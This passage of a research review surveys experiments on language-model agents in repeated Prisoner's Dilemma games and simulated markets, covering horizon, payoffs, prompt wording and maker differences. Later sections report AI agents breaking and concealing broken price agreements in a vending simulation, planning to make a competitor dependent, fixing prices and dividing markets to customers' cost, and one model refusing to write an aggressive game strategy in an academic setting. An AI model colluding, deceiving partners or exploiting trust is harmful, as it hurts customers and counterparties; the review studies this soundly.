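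Gemini and GPT-5 did respond in the direction the theory predicts. Gemini became much less likely to open with cooperation as δ fell, though the size of the drop is uncertain because a second set of figures in the paper's supplement shows a fall only from 98% to 46%. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation but became less forgiving. After a round in which it alone had defected, it cooperated 43 times out of 50 at δ = 0.99 and nine times at δ = 0.5. After mutual defection, the count fell from 50 to 32. Two copies of GPT-5 playing each other would have cooperated almost throughout at every δ, so counting only their cooperative moves would not have revealed the change.

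The one-shot column is harder to explain on this view. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated when no later round could follow and nearly always did when one could, which is close to the largest effect possible. Only Llama behaved the same in both cases, cooperating every time.

The flat rows may be consistent with theory. With these payoffs the cooperation threshold is 0.5, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium at every δ that Pal and colleagues stated. GPT-4o cooperated at all of those values and defected in the one-shot game, as a self-interested player could. Its steadiness looks odd only at exactly 0.5, where cooperation at best breaks even with defection, and does so only if the partner is certain to play grim trigger. A player cooperating out of habit would act clearly differently from one calculating its payoff at δ between zero and 0.5, but the experiment tested no values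 in that range.

The effect of first mentioning an ending in the prompt is better evidence that wording matters. When Llama was told only that there would be several rounds, it cooperated 49 times out of 50 after it alone had defected and 28 times after mutual defection. When it was told that there was a 1% chance of ending after each round, it never cooperated in either situation. Raising that chance to 50% made no difference. Llama seems to have responded to the mention of an ending and ignored its probability.

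GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, behaved similarly but more extremely. Pal and colleagues describe an experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues in which it defected in every round once the prompt gave any chance of the game ending, even a very small one. A player who took that probability into account would not treat a game expected to last about a hundred rounds like a single-round game.

### Changing the payoffs and fixing the end

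A model that weighs the future should also respond to the payoffs, because they enter the same formula. Pal and colleagues tested this with a second set of games in which mutual cooperation paid 10 each and a lone cooperator got 0. A lone defector got 10 + x, and mutual defection paid x each. The threshold is then

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (10 + x − 10)/(10 + x − x) = x/10.

At x = 1, cooperation can be worthwhile even if another round is unlikely. At x = 9, it is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.9. The prompt again gave the game's length only as several rounds, so the models had to guess how long it would last.

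Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 46 out of 50 at x = 1 to 24 at x = 8 and 5 at x = 9. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation 48 times at x = 9, but it became less forgiving as x rose, much as it had when δ fell. GPT-4o nearly always cooperated after mutual defection at x = 1, rarely did so at x = 2, and hardly changed after that. How often Llama forgave a lone defection by its partner varied without any pattern. Claude gave the same answers to all five questions from x = 0 to x = 9.

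The clearest sign of habit comes at x = 10, where each player gets 10 whether both cooperate or both defect, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. No expected future could make cooperation worthwhile with these payoffs. Yet Claude, GPT-4o and Llama opened with cooperation all 50 times, while GPT-5 did so eight times.

The researchers also had the models play actual ten-round games, with the full history in the prompt. Each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model with a copy of itself, played one game described in the prompt as lasting at least ten rounds and one described as lasting exactly ten. Every model cooperated in every round of the "at least ten" games. In the "exactly ten" games, GPT-5 always defected in the last round, while the other four models still cooperated throughout.

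Claude and GPT-4o always defected when the prompt described a single meeting, yet both cooperated in the tenth round of a ten-round game. The two situations are strategically the same, since no later round can follow. The difference was in the text around the choice, which in the tenth round described a repeated interaction and listed nine rounds of mutual cooperation. A tendency to continue an established pattern would explain the change in behavior, but concern for the partner would not, unless the nine rounds had created that concern.

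This result does not extend to longer or shorter games, though. The game had a known end, so the experiment did not vary δ, and no model played a game with a different known length, such as two rounds. GPT-5's switch in the final round also shows that at least one of the five models was responding to how many rounds remained.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues added nine short sentences to the original prompt, one at a time. Four encouraged competition, four encouraged consideration for the other agent, and the ninth told the model to play like a pro. First-round cooperation, out of 50, was as follows.

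| Added instruction | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Outscore the partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Exploit the partner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| Maximize own score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Focus on winning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 50 |
| Play like a professional | 50 | 42 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Any of the four considerate instructions | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

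The considerate instructions asked the models to avoid exploiting their partner, keep the partner's welfare in mind, think about fair outcomes, or be a saint. Every model also cooperated after mutual defection under all of these instructions. The instructions differed mainly in whether they led a model to keep cooperating with a partner who had just taken advantage of it. Every model except Llama did this all 50 times when told to be a saint. Gemini did it 48 times when told to think about fair outcomes, while each of the other models did it three times or fewer.

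Some of these effects provide little evidence about whether models respond to the future, because the instruction changed the model's goal. An agent whose only goal is to finish ahead of its partner should defect however long the game lasts, since an agent that always defects never scores lower than its partner. Similarly, a model that defects when told to exploit someone is just following the instruction.

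Telling a model to maximize its own points, by contrast, should have changed nothing. The prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points, and the theory assumes that players want as many as possible. Cooperation can still be the better plan for such players when the game is long enough. Yet with the added instruction, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from usually or always opening with cooperation to never doing so. In this case, a phrase that often accompanies selfish play seems to have produced it.

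Even so, this does not show that wording outweighs the horizon in general. Telling Claude and GPT-4o that there would be no further interaction moved them from 50 to zero, the same drop that the instruction to maximize points produced. Stating the horizon as a number had no effect on these two models.

Pal and colleagues tested the nine instructions only with an unspecified number of rounds, and they varied δ only with no added instruction. Payne and Alloui-Cros stated δ and also told their models to maximize their total score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated far more at a high δ than at a low one. The instruction to maximize may make some models respond more to δ, or the gap in cooperation may come from the rest of the prompt, which included a request for a reason before each move.

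Other studies reviewed by Pal and colleagues found that wording had large effects on older models. Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 one of 15 character descriptions, such as a community organizer or a ruthless trader, and it cooperated most as the altruistic characters and least as the competitive ones. Huynh and colleagues found that the strategies models appeared to follow depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese. Translating the prompt changes neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds, so a player who cared only about those would have no reason to play differently.

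### Different makers, different habits

Early experiments had already found that models given the same instructions could play very differently. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability, and repeated each game 100 times. They checked that the models understood the game by asking about the rules, past moves and current scores. The models answered most types of question correctly at least 80% of the time.

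Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do and were especially forgiving when the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated. A random partner does not respond to the player's moves, so cooperating can never bring more cooperation later, and the best plan is to defect throughout, however long the game is. The extra cooperation by Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 was therefore either a habit or a failure to detect that the partner was not responding.

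Affonso made the comparison on a much larger scale, with 25 models from seven companies, 38 games and about 827,000 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three games in which players contribute to a common fund, and three other social dilemmas. In these games, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that tested coordination or multi-step reasoning, so general ability does not seem to explain the gap.

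Affonso reports that the company behind a model is a better predictor of the model's cooperation than its size, generation or use of written reasoning. Affonso's explanation is that models learn strategic competence from text that all companies use, and learn how far to cooperate from each company's own later training. The models' written reasons fit this explanation. Fairness came up 4.7 times per thousand words in Claude Opus 4.6's reasons and 0.2 times in GPT-5 Nano's, while equilibrium and optimal play came up more often in GPT-5 Nano's.

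The company that made a model predicts its cooperation less well than this suggests. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, but OpenAI's eight models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's six from 8% to 57%. Affonso did not formally test the effect of company because each had too few models. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, while the 16 cheaper ones also played against each other. Anthropic's two cheaper models cooperated about 40% of the time, less than Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in the same set of matches.

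Changes from one generation to the next were as large as the differences between companies, and they went in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's Mini models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 29% in Gemini 2.5 and 57% in Gemini 3. Neither trend held for every model. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro.

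These shifts are strong evidence that how a company builds a model affects its cooperation, since the games and prompts stayed the same. The specific cause is unclear, because successive versions differ in size and data as well as in later training. Pal and colleagues describe more direct evidence that training can have this effect. Tennant and colleagues trained a small model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with rewards based on moral principles, to see whether this could replace selfish strategies. They concluded that the approach was a promising way to align models with human moral values.

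But training and the future could both affect cooperation, because a model could learn in training to take later rounds into account. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest this, since models with more training responded more strongly to a continuing game in the shared-resource task.

### The last round again

Affonso divides the models into three types by how they behaved as the known final round approached. Some cooperated to the end, some cooperated until the last round and then defected, and some defected from the start. This report cited the first two types earlier as evidence that some models respond to the horizon and others do not. The fuller figures, in per cent, show how large the differences are and where the classification is less clear.

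| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 provide the best evidence for a trained habit of cooperating. Their cooperation did not fall between the ninth round and the tenth, although they had been told in the prompt that the tenth was the last. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate in only 10% to 20% of final rounds.

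Not every Anthropic model had this habit, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in the last round. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, behaved like Google's. A company's training may influence how much its models cooperate without determining how they respond to the last round.

GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% cooperation rate is weaker evidence of a habit than it appears. Affonso's prompts always gave the number of rounds, and in that case backward induction prescribes constant defection for a self-interested player. The decline in cooperation across OpenAI's smaller models could mean that later versions were less inclined to cooperate in general, or that they were more inclined to apply backward induction. Testing them with an indefinite horizon and a high δ would distinguish these explanations, because backward induction does not rule out cooperation under those conditions.

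The experiment also cannot show that the future has no effect on the other models, because it did not vary the game's length or δ. Two models that differ by 70 percentage points in the same ten-round game might both cooperate more in a longer one.

A comparison between two studies counts somewhat against the idea that models have fixed habits. When Pal and colleagues added no instruction, Llama 3.3 70B always opened by cooperating, even in a one-shot game. In Affonso's experiment, the same model cooperated in only 20% of choices across the ten cooperation games, and did so slightly more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated. Affonso's wider range of games may explain some of the gap, but the prompts also differed in their labels, the history they showed and whether the model could write more than one letter. If these prompt differences explain much of the gap,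 a cooperation rate describes the combination of model and prompt.

### Strategies written to order

A model can also write a complete strategy in advance for a program to follow. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each prompt style, they collected 25 strategies of each kind from each model, had GPT-4o turn them into code, and ran them against one another in matches of 1,000 rounds.

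The instruction had a large effect, as one would expect. With the most direct prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in less than a third of rounds, while its cooperative strategies almost always cooperated with one another. The neutral strategies are more informative because the request favoured neither side. For both models, they were nearly the same as the cooperative ones, usually cooperating first and then playing something close to tit-for-tat.

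Willis and colleagues suggest that training meant to align the models with human values may have given them a cooperative bias. They did not test this. A simpler explanation is that a rule like tit-for-tat also works well for a selfish player in a match of 1,000 rounds. A model that fully accounted for the value of a long future would write much the same neutral strategy as one that was merely biased toward cooperation.

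One of the stories the researchers used to disguise the game gave clearer evidence that training mattered. In it, academic scientists could share their findings or hide them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. When the researchers moved a similar situation to commercial engineering, the refusals stopped. The dilemma was the same, so the model must have been responding to the setting.

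Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and found that the same instruction could lead them to write very different strategies. Aggressive strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with cooperative ones in 3% of rounds, compared with 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two Google models differed more than most pairs of models from different companies.

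Both studies also let the three attitudes compete in a population of 12 agents. After all the agents had played one another, a copy of one agent replaced an agent chosen at random. An agent's chance of being copied was proportional to its score. This repeated until every agent had the same attitude. If no attitude had an advantage, each would take over with a probability equal to its share of the starting population.

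In the hardest test without random errors, Zúñiga Bolívar started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral, so aggression would take over in 67% of runs if it had no disadvantage. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggression took over. The three columns are for a direct request, a request disguised as a real-world story, and a direct request after which the model criticized and rewrote its strategy.

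| Model | Direct | Story | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 32 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 65 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22 | 46 | 28 |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind the model is the strongest correlate of how these populations end up, but warns that skill at coding may account for part of the difference, because each company's model also turned its own strategies into code. In this test, however, the style of the request mattered at least as much. Averaged over the four models, aggression took over in about 24% of runs with the direct request and 51% with either of the other two styles. Averaged over the three styles, the models ranged from 32% to 53%.

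Good results for individual strategies also don't guarantee a cooperative population. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2026) asked three models for collective and selfish strategies, then simulated users copying the combinations of model and attitude that earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and everyone did worse. A model's default behaviour matters less if its users have a reason to ask for something else.

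The newer strategy-writing results also don't fit well with the large changes between generations that Affonso found. With a direct request and equal numbers of each attitude at the start, aggressive strategies took over in 4% of runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while cooperative strategies took over in 49% for both. GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies produced the most cooperative populations of the four newer models, whereas the smallest GPT-5 models in Affonso's games hardly cooperated at all. These are different models, and writing a plan is a different task from choosing each move. But Affonso's games also had a known end after about ten rounds, while these matches lasted 1,000. The longer future could explain part of the contrast, but neither strategy-writing study could detect such an effect because neither ran shorter matches.

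## The case that a longer future serves exploitation and collusion

Even if agents cooperate more when they expect to meet again, their cooperation can harm someone. An agent may earn a partner's trust over many rounds, then break that trust once the partner can no longer punish it. Rival sellers who cooperate with each other benefit at their customers' expense.

### Trust as an investment

A player who means to betray a trusting partner does best to wait. Take a ten-round game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who plays grim trigger. Steady cooperation earns 30 points. A player who first defects in round k, and keeps defecting afterwards, earns

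3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) = 2k + 12.

An agent that starts defecting in round one earns 14 points, compared with 30 if it starts in round nine and 32 if it waits until round ten. Each round of waiting adds two points, but only defecting in the last round beats steady cooperation. In that case, the partner ends with 27.

Under backward induction, the partner would anticipate this and both players would defect from the start. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little doubt about the other player changes this prediction. In their model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit-for-tat. A selfish player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because a single unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish. The doubting player has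 a reason to cooperate for as long as the imitation is likely to last. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. So in a long enough game, the players cooperate in nearly every round.

A rough calculation shows how small the doubt can be. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise defects from the start, which is the worst case for a cooperator. One plan is to cooperate until the last round and defect there, switching to defection earlier if the partner defects. Over n rounds, this plan beats constant defection by 2(n − 1) points against a tit-for-tat player and loses one point against a constant defector. It is at least as good when

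2p(n − 1) ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/(2n − 1).

In a two-round game, a player needs to see at least a one-in-three chance that the other player is acting in good faith to trust them. A chance of about 5% is enough in a ten-round game, and 0.5% in a hundred-round game. So a longer game makes it easier for a selfish player to pass as trustworthy.

The harm from a final betrayal depends on the stakes. If every round is worth the same, the betrayer gains two extra points whether the game lasts ten rounds or a thousand. In the ten-round game, the victim still earns 27 points, far more than the 10 each player would get if both defected throughout. The argument is stronger when trust raises the stakes, as when a buyer pays promptly for small orders all year, then takes a very large one on credit and never pays.

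The Gemini 3 models whose cooperation fell to 0% in round ten played as the theory describes. But we can't tell from their moves alone whether they planned the betrayal from the start or noticed in round ten that no more rounds would follow. A cooperative agent can also do badly without a long build-up of trust, since GPT-4o mini died out in the tournament with the shortest matches.

### Betrayal in a simulated year of business

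*Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, is a longer and less tidy test. A model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can send one another emails, goods and money. They know their rivals are AI models but see them only under human pseudonyms.

In July 2026, the players were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, each buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed.

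The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that Opus 5's water sales then dropped to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report Sol, reasoning that it had competed rather than committed fraud. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

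Sol broke the agreement at once, without first building a record of good faith, so its betrayal was not the patient kind that Kreps and colleagues' model predicts. Sol did this even though it would be dealing with the same rivals for the rest of the year, and its advantage shrank as soon as Opus 5 matched the price.

A breach that the partner does not notice is a better example of profiting from trust, because the agent that broke the agreement can keep gaining until it is discovered. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 concealed a broken agreement from Kimi K3 for a week. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in all, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 still finished second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

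In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, planned to use a long relationship to exploit a competitor. It planned to become the competitor's wholesale supplier and wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Such dependence is worth creating only if many more sales will follow. However, this is only one quoted plan. Every game also covered a full year, so none of these results can show whether models would betray one another less in a shorter game.

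### What a price cut gains and loses

Price-fixing needs no betrayal. It works because each seller keeps faith with the other, and the threshold formula explains why they might. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, apply it to two sellers who each set a price in every period. Each seller earns π_c per period while both keep to a high price, and π* per period if both charge the competitive price. A seller who undercuts while the other holds the high price earns π_d for that period. If any undercutting brings competitive prices forever after, holding the high price pays when

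δ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π*).

This is the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) from the Prisoner's Dilemma, with profits in place of points. Here δ is the seller's patience, the weight it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A seller who values a dollar next period at 95 cents today makes the same calculation as one who sees a 95% chance of a next period.

In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, each unit costs $1 to make, and the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1 is

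Q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither seller. Per 100 potential customers, this formula gives each seller a profit of about $22.30 if both charge the competitive price of $1.47, and $32.70 if both charge $1.80. A seller whose rival charges $1.80 earns the most, $36.40, by charging about $1.61. It therefore gains $3.70 once by undercutting and then loses $10.40 in every later period. The threshold is 3.7/14.1, or about 0.26, so even a rather impatient seller should keep charging $1.80.

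In Keppo and colleagues' model, the threshold rises with the agreed price, because a higher price leaves more customers for an undercutter to win. It also depends on whether the rival notices. If the rival detects a price cut with probability ρ, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π_c + ρ(π_c − π*)).

With the profits above, the threshold is 0.26 when detection is certain, 0.42 when the chance of detection is one in two, and 0.78 when it is one in ten. Both sellers have to meet the condition, so one short-sighted seller should be enough to bring prices down.

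### Patient and short-sighted sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with agents built on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The prompt gave each agent its cost, a figure for its patience, its own latest plan, and up to 100 past periods of prices, sales and profits. It did not include the demand formula or the number of periods, and the agents could not send messages. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 periods in a row, the study's criterion for convergence.

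| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Periods to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient (0.95) | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted (0) | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one without the rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | $1.51 | 3% | never |
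| Patient, against a fixed Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| Patient, against a Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |
| Two patient, 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |

The first two rows strongly support the collusion argument. With the same model and market, raising the patience figure from 0 to 0.95 moved the price from the competitive level most of the way to $1.92, the price that would maximise the sellers' joint profit. In their written reasons, the patient agents often mentioned avoiding a price war. But the experiment tested only these two values, one far below the threshold of 0.26 and the other far above it, so it can't show where between them the change happens.

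When a patient agent was paired with a short-sighted one, prices stayed 10% above the competitive level. This is higher than theory predicts, because a seller with no concern for the future has no reason to keep its price high. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted one $1.60. The most profitable reply to $1.65 would have been about $1.55, so some of the excess may just be imprecise pricing by the short-sighted agent.

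When one seller could not see its rival's prices, the rival undercut it. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the better-informed agent first raised its price to $1.65 to see whether the other would follow. The other agent could not see the increase and stayed at $1.60, and the informed agent then settled at $1.55. This fits the prediction that poor detection makes undercutting safe. Keppo and colleagues attribute the lower prices to unequal access to data, but they did not test two uninformed sellers. In their own model, the missing information matters rather than the inequality, so two uninformed sellers should find collusion even harder.

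### More sellers and different sellers

Collusion among four or five sellers was slower and weaker, as the usual theory of markets predicts, but the percentages in the table understate it because they compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Three sellers therefore priced about 46% above the competitive price for their market, four sellers 23% and five sellers 15%, even though the five never settled on a common price. The three sellers' average of $2.00 is exactly what a single owner of all three products would charge.

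Q-learning is an older method in which a program learns by trial and error how much profit each price brings in the long run, given the prices in the previous period. Keppo and colleagues trained two such programs against each other, then paired one of them with a language model agent. The agent held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation. The program's price kept jumping, and the agent eventually lowered its own. Keppo and colleagues argue that the program could not recognize steady pricing as an offer to cooperate because it had been trained to respond to a copy of itself, not to a language model agent.

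Two language models of different sizes ended up at almost the same price as two equal models, but took more than twice as long to converge. The larger model set a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one experimented before settling near it.

Real markets also contain people who set prices by hand. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calculates how one such person affects a collusive market. In the model, the cheapest seller wins every customer, and prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. The person can use any pricing method that, over time, earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have. If a seller with no more than the median profit switches to such a method in a market of N sellers, the average price falls to at most about (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred.

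With two sellers the bound is 0.85, so the result rules out little in the small markets where collusion is easiest. The result also assumes that the AI agents keep the strategies they chose before the person took over. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can adapt to that person, prices can stay high however many sellers there are.

### Patience as an instruction

In all these experiments, the prompt stated an agent's patience as a number. The agents lost nothing by waiting, and the market was no more likely to end for a short-sighted agent than for a patient one. An agent might therefore have used the number to calculate its prices, or it might have taken "patient" as a hint to price high and "short-sighted" as a hint to price low.

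Keppo and colleagues repeated the main conditions with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, running each five times. Two patient agents again charged the most and two short-sighted agents the least, but the prices were much further apart. Two patient agents charged $2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price, while two short-sighted agents charged $1.05, 29% below it. The mixed pair charged 36% above the competitive price, and the pair with unequal data 42% above it.

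These prices are hard to explain as calculated self-interest. At $2.31, customers paid far more than under competition, but the demand formula gives each seller only about $23.90 per 100 potential customers, compared with $22.30 from competing and $33.75 at the joint-profit price. At $1.05, each short-sighted seller earned about $2.30. Either could have more than tripled that immediately by charging $1.30, which a seller who cares only about today's profit should want to do. GPT-5-mini seems to have understood whether each instruction called for higher or lower prices but moved too far in both cases, while the DeepSeek agents' prices were close to the theoretical ones.

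GPT-5-mini also responded strongly to an instruction not to collude, which led two patient agents to charge $1.04, close to their cost. The instruction removed the entire effect of patience, much as one added sentence changed most models' opening moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Fear of a price war

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had already put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market with the same demand formula. Each agent set prices for 300 periods, and its prompt included the history of up to 100 past periods and notes it had written to itself. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program.

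They compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. The first told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced substantially higher prices, sometimes above the price that maximizes joint profit, and profits near the maximum. Even without the hint about lower prices, the agents given the first version answered correctly when asked about it directly.

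When one agent of each kind competed in the same market, the one with the undercutting hint charged less and earned more. So a less cooperative rival can exploit an agent that tries to keep prices high.

To find out whether fear of retaliation kept prices up, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then reset the simulation to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences and let it set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by about four cents on average, or 5% of the markup at the joint-profit price. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. Writing about future retaliation therefore had a small effect on an agent's price.

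The agents also responded slightly to each other's price changes. With the profitability prompt, a competitor's price cut of ten cents was associated with a cut of about one cent by the agent in the next period, after which the agent's price slowly returned. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, the mechanism economists expect behind collusion.

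At face value, such a punishment is too weak to deter price cuts. If both sellers charged $1.80 and one cut its price permanently to $1.61, the measured response implies that the other would lower its price by only about four cents. The first seller would keep earning about $34.80 per 100 potential customers, up from $32.70. The price changes in the data were mostly small, and a large cut might have provoked a harsher reaction. If not, the agents kept prices high out of fear of a price war that their competitor would not have started.

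Fish and colleagues also tried to make agents less patient. They took the prompt with the undercutting hint and added that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was $1.685 over 12 runs, compared with $1.689 without the addition. The researchers note that people in laboratory experiments, by contrast, collude less when the future counts for less. The added words also made the agents' plans 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, perhaps because any mention of the future led the agents to consider retaliation.

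This does not necessarily contradict Keppo and colleagues' result, because the instruction was far milder. Any seller with a patience below 1, even one at 0.95, prefers earlier profit, so an agent could follow the new wording and still price as before. GPT-4 is also an old model. When Fish and colleagues ran the profitability prompt on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79 and profits were a little under halfway from the competitive level to the maximum. They did not repeat the patience test with the newer model.

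High prices may also have a cause unrelated to the future. *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* describes a market in which both sellers take advice from the same AI model. If the model tends to recommend high prices, and its makers retrain it on the sellers' results, prices can rise without any threat of punishment. Such a tendency could explain part of Fish and colleagues' result, since both sellers in each of their pairs ran on the same model. But it can't explain why Keppo and colleagues' short-sighted pair priced at the competitive level, since that pair ran on the same model as the patient pair.

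### Dividing the market

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms decide how much of each of two products to supply. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total supply. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. Both firms ran on the same model, saw the last 15 rounds and did not know that the game would last 50.

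If the firms compete, each sells 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each sells only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at a price of 70 and earn 1,800. A firm that returned to its rival's market for one round could sell 20 units there and earn 200 more. If this brought back full competition, the firm would lose about 356 in every later round. The threshold is 200/556, or about 0.36.

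In the GPT-4.1 run that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, the firms divided the products completely. Customers' total benefit, the gap between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its level under competition. Of the six models tested from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, many divided the markets, but only a few also restricted supply enough to hurt customers. Each firm's cost advantage gave it an innocent reason to favour one product, but GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

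Once a firm had left a market, it never went back. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents understood that returning would provoke retaliation. But each agent received its own earlier plan in every round, so it may equally have just kept following that plan. Because no firm returned, nobody saw whether the other firm would have retaliated. Forcing a firm to return, as Yao and colleagues forced quantities up in their Cournot game, would help to separate the two explanations.

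### Price agreements in richer simulations

All these pricing experiments leave out most of what makes real collusion difficult. Costs and demand stay fixed, no new competitor arrives, and nobody enforces the law. But the experiments also leave out communication, which makes collusion easier. In the simulated auctions of *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. The only goal the prompt gave them was to maximise total profit over the trading session, but it also described their role as purely to execute, which may have discouraged scruples.

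Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins only where all the local competitors used them. This agrees with the finding that dissimilar sellers struggle to collude. But the evidence from real markets concerns older software, so it does not show how language model agents would behave.

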